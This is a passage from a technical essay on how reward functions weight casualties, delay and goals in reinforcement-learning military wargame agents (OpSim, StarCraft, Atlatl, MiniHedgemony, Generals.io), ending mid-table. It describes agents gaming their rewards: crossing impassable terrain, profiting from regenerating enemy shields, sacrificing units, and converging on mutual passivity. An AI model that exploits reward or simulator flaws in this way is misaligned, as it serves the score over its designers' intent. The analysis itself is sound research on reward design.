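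Discounting narrows the gap but does not close it. With γ = 0.99, waiting loses about 9.5 points and advancing loses about 2.2, so advancing would still be worth seven destroyed units. Goecks and colleagues give no discount factor for their agents, although they cite work by Boron and Darken in which the discount factor changed the tactics agents learned.

The distance term could even produce a higher score when a unit dies than when it survives. If a destroyed unit stops losing points for distance, a unit stuck 10 kilometres from its goal with nothing useful to do loses 1 point if it dies and 0.1 points per step if it lives, so dying gives the higher score when more than ten steps remain. If the penalty continues after death, this incentive disappears. The paper doesn't specify which rule the simulator used.

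### What a mean reward of 195 implies

The scores that Goecks and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with these weights. At the point in training from which they took the final agent, the rolling average reward was 195 for Blue and −317 for Red. In the test battles, Red lost 8.4 units on average and Blue lost 0.4, which at one point per unit gives Blue a net 8 points. The distance term can only subtract, so the other 187 points would have to come from damage to Red. At 0.5 points each time, Blue would have to be rewarded for damage about 374 times, or nearly 30 times per Red unit if Red had 13 units, as it did in 2022. Damaging and then destroying all 13 units once would earn only 19.5 points.

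The gap could exist because the simulator rewarded damage repeatedly, giving points for every hit or for every step in which a Red unit remained damaged. This is an inference, and other explanations also fit the published figures. The reward might have counted individual vehicles, while the casualty figures counted companies and platoons. The software might also have added up the same team reward once for each Blue unit, or multiplied all rewards by a constant.

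The two averages add up to −122. Blue gains from attrition whatever Red loses, so if both sides used the same formula and the averages cover the same battles, the attrition parts cancel and the −122 must be the two sides' combined distance penalties. Blue's net gain from attrition would then be between 195 and 317, which would make attrition most of its score.

The exchange rate between delay and losses depends on which explanation is correct. If a constant multiplied everything, the rate calculated above stands. If damage earned points repeatedly, the example overstates the goal's influence, and the reward also favors leaving enemy units damaged. A unit that yields 0.5 points for every step it stays damaged is worth more crippled than destroyed when more than two steps remain. This would be the same kind of fault as the regenerating shields in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. If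 Red had 13 units, the OpSim agent destroyed most of those it could have left crippled, so it had not learned to exploit such a fault consistently.

### Fewer casualties and a warning about sacrifice

The researchers ran 39 simulations in parallel and collected 212,000 training battles in 44 hours. They froze the network at the point where Blue's average reward was highest and ran 100 test battles. For comparison, they used a commander that followed rules military experts had written from doctrine. Blue lost 0.4 units per battle with the trained commander, compared with about 4 with the rule-based one, while Red lost 8.4 compared with 5.4.

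The trained agent achieved this by sending only tank companies and infantry companies mounted in Bradley fighting vehicles into combat, while keeping more vulnerable units away from Red. The reward deducts one point for any destroyed unit, whatever its type, so it discourages exposing fragile units that destroy few enemies. A commander might value the units differently but would probably approve of the result.

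In the same paper, Goecks and colleagues warn that the learned policies are "willing to sacrifice assets" when this leads to a higher reward at the end of the scenario, which a human commander might not accept. They tried to prevent this by penalising losses, but found it hard to balance the penalty against the other goals in the reward. They give no example of a sacrifice and don't report how often it happened.

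The warning is compatible with the low casualties. A policy's willingness to accept losses shows only when accepting them brings some gain, and this battle may have offered few such opportunities. Park and colleagues describe Blue as the stronger force, built with the traditional three-to-one rule for attackers in mind. An agent that can win with few losses will do so at almost any casualty weight above zero. To find the weight's effect, the researchers would have had to strengthen Red step by step and record when the agent stopped attacking, or retrain the agent with different penalties. They report neither test, and comparing the agent with the rule-based commander can't replace them because that commander wasn't designed to maximise this reward.

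Low casualties can also come from a fault in the simulator. In early experiments, the researchers found that their agent had learned to drive armoured units across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. They don't identify the terrain. If it was the river bed, Blue could have avoided the two defended crossing points, and the attack would have looked safer than a real one. According to Goecks and colleagues, such faults often go unnoticed until someone studies how the trained policy behaves. They recommend visualisation tools for this and regard the agents as a way to find weaknesses in simulators.

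### The revised reward of 2022

Park and colleagues describe the opposite danger: rewarding an agent for destroying the enemy and penalizing it for losses can lead it to avoid fighting, depending on how the risks and benefits compare. Their revised reward kept both terms and added a penalty for being away from the goals in the operation order. The goals gave the agent a reason to advance even where combat alone wasn't worth the risk, and the researchers hoped they would also speed up learning. Units without a goal lost points for moving. Each component of the reward was scaled to lie between −2 and 2, but the paper doesn't give the weights, so readers can't calculate an exchange rate between the components.

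At first the agent's units scattered at random. After 30,000 battles the agent had learned to attack with Apache helicopters, but its ground units still failed to reach their goals. After 420,000 battles a tank company was calling in artillery as it advanced. By 950,000 battles another tank company was taking a different route from the one in the human plan, going north to avoid detection and destroy Red's artillery early.

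In ten evaluation runs, Blue destroyed the entire Red force, and most Blue units finished fully capable. Only the scouts and a tank platoon took losses, which stayed below 20 percent. The results look better than those of 2021, but the new reward may not be the reason, because the researchers had also given the agent more information about each unit and trained it on over four times as many battles.

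They started from random behaviour because, they write, imitating a human expert first would have shortened training but might have kept the agent from finding new plans. *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (Waytowich, Hare and colleagues, 2022) instead used one human demonstration to guide learning on the StarCraft version of TigerClaw. A demonstration reflects some of the human's judgment about acceptable losses, which the designer then doesn't have to express as a number. However, a single demonstration shows that judgment in only one set of circumstances.

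### A benchmark with no penalty for friendly deaths

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used research benchmark built on the same game, consists of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit and sees only what is near it. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, judge agents by the share of battles they win and use the reward only for training. They describe the default reward as based on damage dealt and received, with points for enemy units killed, deductions for allied units killed, and a bonus or penalty for the outcome. Users can change the values and switch parts on or off.

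Papers that have used the software describe a default reward without the deductions. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula as points for reducing enemy health, 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, with no deduction for allied losses. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) lists the same 10 and 200 points as the default. *UneVEn* (2020), a paper on a training method for teams, gives the most detailed account. It reports that a setting in the code limits the default reward to positive terms, and that the designers dropped the punishment for losing allies so that QMIX, a popular algorithm, and similar algorithms could solve the battles.

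On this evidence, the default casualty weight is zero. In a battle of eight marines against eight, killing all eight enemies and winning earns 280 points, plus points for damage dealt. Before discounting, a victory scores the same whether one marine survives or all eight do.

Agents trained on the benchmark still learned to protect their units, because surviving units can keep shooting. Samvelyan and colleagues report that QMIX agents retreated when badly hurt in the eight-marine battle and shielded a medical transport in another scenario. Other battles require agents to sacrifice themselves. When seven allied units face 32 creatures that explode on contact, for example, the agents have to spread out so that each explosion hurts as few allies and as many enemies as possible. QMIX learned to do this and won nearly every time.

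Points for damage can also distract agents from winning. In a battle of six against 24, the allied units need to block a narrow passage before they fight. Most of the trained agents never learned this and just collected points for hurting the enemy. *UneVEn* describes another flaw in the default formula, which takes the absolute value of the change in enemy strength. When enemy shields regenerate faster than the agents damage them, the agents gain points for the recovery. Removing this feature improved the win rate on some maps.

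*UneVEn* also reports results with a penalty for allied losses. When allied losses were weighted half as heavily as enemy losses, QMIX and a similar algorithm won almost every battle on the maps tested. When the weights were equal, as in the Army's work, both algorithms failed on many maps, including the supposedly easy eight-marine battle.

Avoiding combat was not the best policy under the equal weights, since the new method in *UneVEn* learned to win on the same maps. The standard algorithms failed because of how teams learn. Suppose two agents earn r points if they attack together, lose p if only one attacks, and score 0 if neither does. Early in training each attacks at random, with probability c. An agent that attacks then expects rc − p(1 − c), and one that holds back expects −pc. As long as c is below one half, attacking looks worse whenever

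p > rc / (1 − 2c).

If the partner attacks a third of the time, an agent learns to hold back under any penalty larger than r, even though attacking together would earn r with no penalty. Each agent that holds back makes attacking look worse to the other, so the mistake reinforces itself. Lowering the penalty would fix this, as would a training method that gets the agents to try attacking together. *UneVEn* uses such a method. Its agents also learn about tasks with slightly different weights, some of which penalize losses less, and use what they learn to decide which actions to try in the original battle.

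## The Naval Postgraduate School's hex wargame

Designers can also keep agents from avoiding combat by reducing their later gains when they take losses, rather than penalizing the losses directly. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, have done this in Atlatl, a small wargame played on a hexagonal grid. In *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Cannon and Goericke trained agents in eight Atlatl scenarios, most of them small enough for a person to work out the best plan by hand. Both were students at the school, one a US Marine captain and the other a German Army major.

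Atlatl is deliberately simple so that researchers can try new methods quickly. In *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, Black and Darken (2024) describe the long-term goal as an agent that outperforms people and can advise military planners.

### The rules and the double charge for Blue losses

The two sides take turns, and each unit can move or fire once per turn. Every unit starts with 100 points of strength. Infantry can fire only into a neighbouring hexagon. On open ground, an infantry unit's shot at another does damage equal to half the shooter's remaining strength, so a full-strength unit does 50 points of damage. Damage does not depend on chance. A unit that falls below 50 leaves the game, and the opponent also gets credit for its remaining strength. In the simplest scenarios, Red stays where it is and shoots at a random Blue unit next to it. Most games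 last 20 turns, or until one side has no units left.

Cannon and Goericke kept score from Blue's point of view:

- +1 for each point of strength that Red loses
- −2 for each point of strength that Blue loses
- a fixed number of points for each turn in which Blue holds a city, and a deduction when Red holds it.

Cannon and Goericke explain the double weight on Blue's losses by an advantage that the game's structure gives Red, and they write that it helps simulate the superiority of the defence. An attacking infantry unit uses up its turn moving next to its target, so a defender that waits gets the first shot. But that shot already takes 50 points of Blue's strength, and doubling the weight counts the same advantage a second time. The weight also depends on a side's colour, not its role, so Blue's losses would count double even if Blue were defending.

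The designers therefore did not intend the 2 as a judgment about how much Blue's soldiers are worth. An agent trained directly on the score would still behave as if it were one, because the formula does not include the designers' reasons.

### A perfect attack that scores zero

In the basic scenario, two Blue infantry units face one stationary Red unit, with no city on the map. Blue's best attack goes as follows:

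1. Both Blue units move next to Red on the same turn.
2. Red fires at one of them and removes 50 points of strength. The score is −100.
3. Both Blue units fire. The fresh one does 50 points of damage and the damaged one does 25, which leaves Red with 25.
4. Red is now below 50 and leaves the game. Blue gets credit for all 100 points of its strength, and the score returns to 0.

Never attacking also scores 0. With a casualty weight of w per point of strength, the attack scores 100 − 50w, so it scores 50 at a weight of 1 and breaks even at a weight of 2. At a weight of 2, any discounting makes the attack worse than staying away, because the loss comes before the gain.

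Poorly coordinated attacks do much worse. A Blue unit that attacks alone loses 50 points of strength, fires back for 25 points of damage, and is then knocked out by Red's second shot, for a score of −175. Most attacks early in training would end this way, so an agent trained on the score would probably learn to hold back, as some StarCraft teams did under equal weights.

### A training reward that never goes below zero

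Cannon and Goericke trained their agents on a modified version of the score:

reward = max(change in score, 0) × (Blue units still alive ÷ Blue units at the start).

A turn that lowers the score counts as zero, and any gain is multiplied by the share of the force that survives. In the basic scenario, that share is measured in strength instead of units. The turn when Red's first shot lands therefore counts as zero, and the later gain of 100 shrinks to 100 × 150/200, or 75. Staying away still scores 0, so attacking is now clearly better.

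Doubling the penalty for Blue's losses has almost no effect on this reward, because a turn in which Blue only loses strength counts as zero whether the score multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 20. The multiplier could matter only if a gain and a loss fell in the same scoring step, and the thesis's worked totals count Blue's fire and Red's reply separately. In the basic scenario, losing 50 points of strength lowers the reward by 25. That is half a point per point of strength, a quarter of the penalty in the official score.

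That penalty varies because a loss only reduces gains that are still to come, so there is no penalty once no gains remain. If Blue started with N units and G points of gains lie ahead, losing one more unit reduces the reward by G/N, plus any gains that Blue can no longer win without it. With two starting units and 100 points to come, G/N is 50. In the largest scenario, Blue has twelve units and the trained agents earned a total reward of nearly 400. If 400 points lie ahead, losing a unit reduces the reward by about 33, while the game score deducts 200 for a unit lost at full strength.

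In the version that counts units, damage that doesn't destroy a unit never directly lowers the reward, although a weakened unit does less damage and is easier to destroy. The total reward also can't fall below zero, so if doing nothing earns zero, any plan that earns even one point is better, however many lives are lost. Clipping the reward prevents passivity by removing the negative totals that would have made passivity the right choice.

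### Where the reward and the score disagree

The thesis reports enough figures to compare the two measures in several scenarios. The reward is based on strength in the first scenario and on the number of units in the others.

| Scenario | Plan | Blue strength lost | Game score | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two against one | Stay away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two against one | Attack together | 50 | 0 | 75 |
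| Two against two | Stay away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two against two | Destroy both, Red's second unit hits the weak Blue unit first | 125 | −50 | 150 |
| Two against two | Destroy both, Red's second unit hits the fresh Blue unit first | 150 | −100 | 175 |
| Two against one, city worth 20 a turn | Go round Red to the city | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Two against one, city worth 20 a turn | Destroy Red together, then take the city | 50 | 120 | 220 |
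| Two against one, city worth 20 a turn | Split up during the fight | 75 | 110 | 260 |

In the two-against-two battle, the attack that Cannon and Goericke call optimal scores −50 or −100 in the game, so Blue would have done better by not attacking. The scores are negative only because the game counts Blue's losses double. At a weight of 1, the same attack would score 75 or 50.

The reward even ranks the attack's two outcomes in the wrong order. Red's random choice of target decides which one occurs, and Blue earns more reward in the one that leaves it with less strength, because the reward Blue loses with a unit depends on when the unit dies. If Red destroys the weakened Blue unit at the start of the second fight, only half the force is left to collect points for the second enemy. If Red shoots the fresh unit first, Blue collects half of those points before it loses a unit.

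In the city scenario, when Red's first shot hits the Blue unit nearer the city, the agent can have that unit stay and help finish Red off, or leave for the city and arrive two turns sooner. Leaving gains 40 points for the city, but the other unit loses 25 more points of strength, worth 50 points in the game. Staying therefore scores 10 points higher, but leaving earns 40 points more reward because the extra damage doesn't destroy a unit. Three of the five agents learned to leave, which Cannon and Goericke acknowledge lowers both Blue's strength and its score.

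Blue gets its best game score in this scenario by avoiding a fight. It can go round Red without losses and hold the city for ten turns, which scores 200. If the reward for holding the city is v points per turn, going round earns a reward of 10v, while fighting first earns an average of 100 + 7v, so the reward favours fighting when v is below about 33. The game score never favours fighting, because the fight adds nothing to it at best and delays the capture of the city. When v is 60, both the reward and the game score favour going round, and all five agents did so.

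### Successes, failures and a sacrificed unit

Most agents learned to attack with their units together. In the basic scenario with fixed starting positions, three out of five attacked perfectly after a few thousand training steps. A fourth learned the attack but lost it at around 600,000 steps. The fifth only ever attacked with one unit. Under the combat rules, if that unit fires once and Red then destroys it, the attack earns a reward of about 19 points, even though its game score is −175. The agent therefore had a small positive reward for continuing to attack with one unit.

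When the units started in random positions, none of the five agents managed a perfect attack in all ten test games, even after five million steps. Their average scores remained below 0 throughout training, and an agent that never moved would have scored higher than all of them.

When three Blue units face two enemy units, the best plan sends two against the stronger enemy and one against the weaker. With fixed starting positions, four of the five agents found this plan, while the fifth left one unit idle and used the same pair for both fights. With varied starting positions, some attacks on the stronger enemy were badly timed and left Blue with two units at half strength and one at 75 percent. Cannon and Goericke note that the damage lowered the score but not the reward, because all three units survived.

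Going straight for the city was a common failure as measured by the reward. In one scenario, five agents trained on five maps, with a city worth 24 points per turn in a different place on each. All five agents played the first four maps perfectly. On the fifth, four of them ignored Red and occupied the city, for a reward of 384 instead of the 436 or 484 available to an agent that attacked first. But attacking first gives a game score of only 334 or 336. If the four agents reached the city undamaged, their game score was 384, higher than that of the agent that succeeded by the reward measure.

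The thesis also describes a clear case of sacrifice. When Red blocked the passage to the city on a map with a barrier between the two sides, the trained agent sent one unit to do as much damage as it could before Red destroyed it, then used the other to finish Red off and take the city. The game score subtracts 200 points for losing a full-strength unit and adds 100 for destroying Red, so the plan avoids a net loss only if the city adds at least 100. But the agent's training reward gave nothing for waiting behind the barrier, so any gain justified losing the unit.

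In another position on that map, the same agent protected its damaged unit. It attacked from rough ground, then withdrew the damaged unit after the exchange and brought up the fresh one. A live unit raises the reward for every later gain, so protecting it could increase the agent's total reward while there was still a city to take. Both behaviours are consistent with a reward in which a unit's value depends on what it can still help to earn.

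Some failures had causes other than the reward. Agents trained from one starting position and tested from fourteen attacked correctly from only six and moved at random from the others, because the software converted the hexagons into a rectangular table in a way that made odd and even columns look different. Training a Red agent against a trained Blue one also went badly. The Blue agent had learned against a scripted Red that stayed still, and it behaved randomly once Red moved.

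### The last turn and the 25-point bonus

A loss that costs nothing once there is nothing left to gain should cause trouble at the end of the game. Black and Darken (2024), in *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a problem and a remedy for it. Their version of Atlatl scores losses on both sides equally, one point for one, and a city brings its owner 24 points per phase, even after the occupying unit has moved on. The reward is

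reward = max(change in score, 0) × (current Blue strength ÷ starting Blue strength) + 25 if the game has just ended.

Using strength instead of units means that damage reduces later gains even if the unit survives. This doesn't help on the last turn, when a unit that moves next to an enemy has no time left to fire but Red may still shoot at it. If it did, the game score would fall by 50 or more, while the reward would typically be the same as for staying out of range. With equal rewards, the agent has no reason to prefer either move, so it follows whatever habits it acquired earlier in the game.

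Black and Darken report, as a finding of their own research, that the 25-point bonus discourages units from moving into enemy range on the last turn. The formula as printed shouldn't have that effect. On the last turn, the game ends at the same moment whether or not a unit advances, and the bonus is 25 either way, so it doesn't change how the options rank.

The bonus can change the best policy only if some policies end the game sooner than others. With Black and Darken's discount factor of 0.93, a bonus of 25 that arrives twenty steps from now is worth about 6, so ending the game immediately gains about 19 points. Blue therefore has a reason to destroy Red quickly. A Blue force with little left to gain also has a reason to get itself destroyed, because the game ends when either side has no units left and, under the formula, the loser gets the bonus too. A unit in OpSim that dies to escape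 its distance penalty would have a similar incentive.

The most likely explanation is that the software multiplies the bonus by the surviving share of the force, although the printed formula does not. For a force that began with 200 points of strength, losing 50 on the last turn would then reduce the reward by 6.25 points, enough to break the tie in favour of caution. The bonus would then be a small version of the value per survivor in the battle models Taylor reviewed. Alternatively, the constant may have changed the course of training without changing the best policy, since neural networks only approximate the value of each action and small errors decide between equal options. But that gives no reason to expect caution in particular. One could settle the question by training agents with no bonus, a constant bonus and a bonus scaled by survivors, then counting their last-turn moves into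 enemy range.

Even a scaled bonus of 25 would give casualties little weight. Ending the game with a quarter of the force lost would lower the score about as much as giving up a quarter of the points the city yields in one phase.

### Massing or splitting the force

The discount factor can also change how an agent fights, as Boron found in a 2020 thesis at the same school, supervised by Darken. Boron trained agents on a featureless battlefield. Cannon and Goericke summarise a battle from the thesis in which three Blue units faced two Red units, one weaker than the other. With a discount factor above 0.98, all three Blue units attacked the stronger enemy together and then moved on to the weaker one. Below 0.98, two units attacked the stronger enemy while the third attacked the weaker one alone, and the two joined the third afterwards.

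Military doctrine calls concentrating everything on one target "mass" and assigning the minimum necessary to a secondary target "economy of force." In the wargame, the choice between them depended on the discount factor, with the casualty weight unchanged. Officers usually present this choice as a judgment about the situation.

The discount factor sets the trade-off between results and time. Suppose, as an invented example, that massing takes ten steps longer than splitting but earns more because Blue loses less. At a discount factor of 0.98, ten steps reduce a reward to about 82 percent of its value, so massing has to earn about 22 percent more than splitting to be the better plan. The required margin is about 11 percent at 0.99 and 67 percent at 0.95. Any battle in which the safer plan earns more but takes longer will have a discount factor at which the best plan switches.

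Cannon and Goericke couldn't reproduce the switch in Atlatl because two infantry units can usually destroy an enemy infantry unit before it fires again. A third attacker would have nothing to do, so splitting the force is best in any case. The figure of 0.98 therefore applies to Boron's simulator, not to combat in general.

The effect of the discount factor also depends on what counts as a step. In Atlatl, the agent chooses an action for one unit at a time. If each choice is one step, a side with four units takes four steps per turn, and Black and Darken's factor of 0.93 reduces a reward one turn away to 75 percent of its value. With twelve units, the same reward falls to 42 percent. The same factor therefore makes an agent with a larger army more short-sighted. For a force of nine units, a city six turns' march away is worth about 2 percent of its nominal value.

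This may help explain why Black and Darken found that their agents did well on small boards and badly on large ones. They trained agents for ten million steps on boards from 3 × 3 to 12 × 12, with more units on the larger boards, and tested each in 100,000 games against a scripted opponent. Their best agent saw its immediate surroundings in detail and the rest of the board in compressed form. It averaged 225 points on the 5 × 5 board, compared with 124 for the scripted player in the same role. On the 6 × 6 board it averaged 88 to the scripted player's 125, and on the 12 × 12 board it averaged −909 to the scripted player's 129.

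Black and Darken attribute the decline to the growing number of possible situations, which was more than the training could cover. That probably explains much of it, but they also kept the discount factor at 0.93 throughout and never let the reward fall below zero. With that floor, an agent that loses most of its army without gaining anything earns the same from those turns as one that keeps its army safe. Retraining on the large boards with a higher discount factor, or with losses counted directly, would show how much each choice matters.

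### Work since 2024

Later work at the school has concentrated on larger battles. Black and Darken's paper on scaling describes an agent that keeps a collection of behaviour models, some scripted and some trained. For each model, a separate network predicts the final game score if Blue follows that model for the rest of the game. Before every move, the agent picks the model with the best predicted score. The agent scored 62.6 percent better than the best single model.

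The method changes how much weight the agent gives to casualties, as well as how well it plays. Each trained model may have learned from a reward that clips losses to zero, but the agent chooses between models by their predicted game score, which includes every point of lost strength. If one model is about to sacrifice a unit for a small gain, the agent can switch to a more cautious one. But at any given moment, it can't be more cautious than the most cautious model in its collection. How much of the improvement comes from weighting casualties differently, and how much from combining models with different strengths, is an open question.

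*Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a doctoral dissertation (Black, 2024), goes further and divides command among three levels. A commander agent sets goals for managers, which set goals for operators that move individual units. Initial tests showed no improvement in performance. A hierarchy also means that casualties can be weighted in more places, since each level trains towards its own goals. An operator rewarded for reaching the hexagon its manager chose may accept losses that the commander's reward would have ruled out.

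*Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), from universities in Lisbon and the Algarve, applies other methods to the same kind of game. It combines recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, with AlphaZero, the algorithm that DeepMind developed for chess and Go. The method is meant for games with hundreds of units, large maps and units that can share a hexagon. The original AlphaZero learns only from wins, losses and draws. A system that keeps this rule needs no casualty weight during training, because casualties matter only as far as they affect the result. How much they count then depends on the victory conditions. If a player wins by holding a town on the last turn, the algorithm will treat a win with one surviving unit as equal to a win with a hundred.

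## Loss penalties in self-play strategy games

Most of the agents described so far trained against a scripted opponent. Such an opponent attacks or holds its ground regardless of its losses, so a Blue agent with a heavy casualty penalty usually still has an enemy to deal with. In self-play, the opponent is also learning. If the reward penalises losses on both sides, both agents can end up not attacking.

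### A student version of a RAND wargame

In 2020 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published Hedgemony, a game for defence planners. Players divide limited resources between the size of their forces, where to station them, new equipment and readiness, without knowing the future. *MiniHedgemony*, a final course project by two Stanford students, Wang and Soatto, adapts the game into a much smaller version for reinforcement learning. The report's footer gives the year as 2025, but the project almost certainly dates from 2026, because the mentors on Stanford's list of projects match the teaching assistants of *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where reports were due by 8 June 2026.

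A game of MiniHedgemony lasts 20 turns. An attacker and a defender with different objectives choose their actions at the same moment, and each sees only part of the situation. Wang and Soatto kept the rules and starting conditions fixed and compared three rewards:

- a plain reward that follows the game's own scoring rules;
- a loss-averse reward that adds a heavier penalty for unfavourable outcomes;
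- an action-cost reward that discourages unnecessary or expensive actions.

They give no figures for either penalty, so readers can't calculate an exchange rate.

Each side first trained for 150 million steps against a rule-based opponent, because two agents that start from random play can reinforce each other's bad habits. The two sides then took turns training against earlier versions of each other.

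Under the plain reward, the agents improved over about 50 generations, with later versions consistently beating earlier ones. The attacker's Elo rating, a measure of relative strength, rose from below 300 to nearly 1600, and the defender's rose from about 1000 to nearly 2000. Under the other two rewards, the agents gradually became passive and their games ran out of time. In several runs, both sides learned to protect their scores instead of trying to win.

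Wang and Soatto wanted to know whether different rewards produce different styles of fighting. They decided to compare styles only among agents whose later versions reliably beat earlier ones, and the agents with added penalties never met this condition. The project therefore doesn't show how a loss-averse agent would fight if it did fight.

### Why both sides wait

A simple model shows how a loss penalty can stop a war. Suppose a win earns 1 point, a defeat loses λ points, and a game that runs out of time scores 0 for both sides. Either side can force a decisive battle. A side that would win that battle with probability p expects p − λ(1 − p) points from attacking, which is above zero only if

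p > λ / (1 + λ).

At λ = 1 the threshold is one half. Unless the two sides are exactly equal, one of them is above it and gains by attacking. At λ = 2 the threshold is two thirds. If the stronger side would win 60 percent of battles, attacking has an expected score of −0.2 for the stronger side and −0.8 for the weaker one. Both do better by waiting, so mutual waiting is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own.

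| Points lost for a defeat (λ) | Chance of winning above which attacking pays | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 70 |
| 2 | 67% | 120 |
| 3 | 75% | 191 |

As in the three-plan example, behaviour jumps from attacking to holding at a threshold. Self-play tends to push both sides below that threshold because it produces evenly matched opponents. An agent playing an exact copy of itself in a game with equal roles wins half the decisive battles, so any λ above 1 makes attacking a losing choice.

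Penalizing each action has the same effect if waiting carries no penalty. If a decisive battle takes 20 actions and each action subtracts 0.02 points, attacking is better than waiting only for a side with more than a 70 percent chance of winning, even at λ = 1.

In the plain game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a battle can't be bad for both. At λ = 2, every decisive battle lowers the two sides' combined score by one point. A designer who wants only Blue to be careful can avoid this by giving Red the negative of Blue's reward. Red earns 2 points for a win and loses 1 for a defeat, so it attacks whenever its chance of winning is above one in three. At least one side always has a reason to fight, but Blue learns against an unusually aggressive enemy. The Naval Postgraduate School's game score, which counts Blue's losses double, would work this way if a Red agent were trained on the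 negative of that score.

The other remedy is to penalize waiting. If each side loses 1 point when time runs out, the threshold at λ = 2 falls from two in three to one in three. Lee and colleagues did something similar for one side by counting a drawn-out battle as a loss for the friendly team.

This model's explanation of MiniHedgemony is less certain. Wang and Soatto suggest that the game's rules already reward caution and that the added penalties rewarded it a second time. That fits the model, since two sources of caution raise the threshold further than one. But the game's roles are unequal. If both sides' ratings are on the same scale, the final defender would beat the final attacker in about ten games out of eleven. An attacker with those odds has little reason to attack even under the plain reward, unless running out of time counts against it. Wang and Soatto don't explain how the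 game scores a time-out.

The passive play could also be a failure of training. Learning was unstable in this game. One earlier set-up improved, collapsed and only partly recovered, and the students got stable results by penalising policies that moved too far from a saved version. A simple test would be to match an agent trained on the plain reward against one of the passive agents and score the games with the loss-averse reward. If the plain-reward agent scored better than a passive agent in its place, waiting was not an equilibrium and training had missed a better policy. If it scored worse, the penalty would be the likelier cause.

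### Reckless and superhuman agents in Generals.io

The agents in Generals.io had the opposite problem. In this online game, two armies grow and spread across a grid, and a player wins by capturing the cell that holds the opponent's general. Opposing units eliminate each other one for one. Some losses lead to later gains. For example, taking a neutral castle uses up 40 to 50 units, but the castle then produces one unit every second turn, so a player who holds it for 80 to 100 turns recovers the loss.

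In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) first trained a network to imitate moves from 16,320 games, each with at least one highly rated player. They then improved it through self-play, scoring a win as 1 and a defeat as −1. The agent soon spent most of its time massing an army and attacking, and experienced players who defended well could beat it.

Straka and Schmid then added a reward for gaining material advantage, which they measured as

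Φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles.

Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's total to the enemy's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The agent gains points when Φ rises and loses them when it falls. With this addition, the agent built up its position and avoided unnecessary risks, and it won 71.9 percent of its games against the agent trained only on wins and losses.

The army term works like a casualty penalty, but how much a lost unit counts relative to an enemy loss depends on the sizes of the two armies. If an agent with 150 units faces an opponent with 100 and each loses ten, the ratio between them rises from 1.5 to about 1.56, so the agent gains from the trade and the opponent loses. The term therefore encourages the stronger side to accept casualties and the weaker side to avoid them.

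*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, by Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), is strong evidence that an agent can learn to play sensibly without a penalty for losses, contrary to what the 2025 results suggest. Their agent started from random play, copied no human games and received only 1 point for a win, −1 for a defeat and 0 for a time-out. Early training games placed the two generals close together, so even random moves sometimes won. After training for seven days on four graphics processors, the agent ranked first in ten consecutive weekly standings on the public server. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

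The agent's reward matches the λ = 1 case in the model above, where a stand-off is stable only between exactly equal sides. Self-play games averaged about 730 turns, well short of the 2,048-turn limit, so the agent had not settled into waiting.

To measure how much shaping helped, Straka and colleagues also trained four agents with a shaping reward for land and army, and four without. After a day of training, the shaped agents led by about 150 Elo points on average. The 71.9 percent win rate of 2025 corresponds to a lead of about 163. After two days the average lead had fallen to 93. Two pairs of agents were level, while in the other two the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 points. The superhuman agent trained on roughly ten times as much play as these agents, and Straka and colleagues expect the benefit of shaping to shrink further with more training, though they haven't tested that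 directly.

The recklessness seen in 2025 was therefore probably a sign of unfinished training, not a necessary result of rewarding only wins. But the two agents differ in too many other ways to be sure, including their networks, training opponents and use of human games.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A theorem explains why the benefit of shaping might fade. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards based on a *potential*, a function Φ that assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its normal reward plus

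F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Adding F never changes which policies are best.

The proof for an episode of N steps is short. Write r₀, r₁, … for the original rewards and s₀, s₁, …, s_N for the states. The return with shaping is

Σ γ^i [r_i + γΦ(s_{i+1}) − Φ(s_i)] = Σ γ^i r_i + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀),

with both sums running from i = 0 to N − 1. Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The starting potential is the same for every policy. If the final potential is zero, shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

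*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping can change which policy is best if the potential is not zero in the state that ends an episode. In its example, one exit has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has no reward but a potential of 1,000. If the designer leaves those potentials in place, the agent prefers the exit with no reward for any γ above about 0.1. The potential must also be zero when an episode ends because the clock runs out.

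The 2026 Generals.io experiments met this condition. Straka and Schmid did not include it in the formula they published in 2025. If their software left the final potential at its usual value and rewards were not discounted, a win from the worst possible material position would have scored 0, the same as a defeat from the best. The shaping would then have changed the agent's goal as well as how fast it learned.

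Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form can make a worse policy optimal in some environments, unless the designer can rule those environments out. The Army's terrain reward for TigerClaw resembled a potential-based reward during a battle, because a unit that retreated lost the points it had gained by crossing. But a unit that was still across when the battle ended kept its points, so the reward could still change the best policy.

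### Why a casualty penalty changes the goal

A casualty penalty matches a form of potential-based shaping except on the last step. Let Φ be w points for each friendly unit still alive, and ignore discounting. When three units die, Φ falls by 3w, which equals the usual penalty. The theorem also requires Φ to drop to zero at the end, so shaping also deducts w for every survivor on the last step.

| Units lost, out of ten | Ordinary casualty penalty | Potential-based version |
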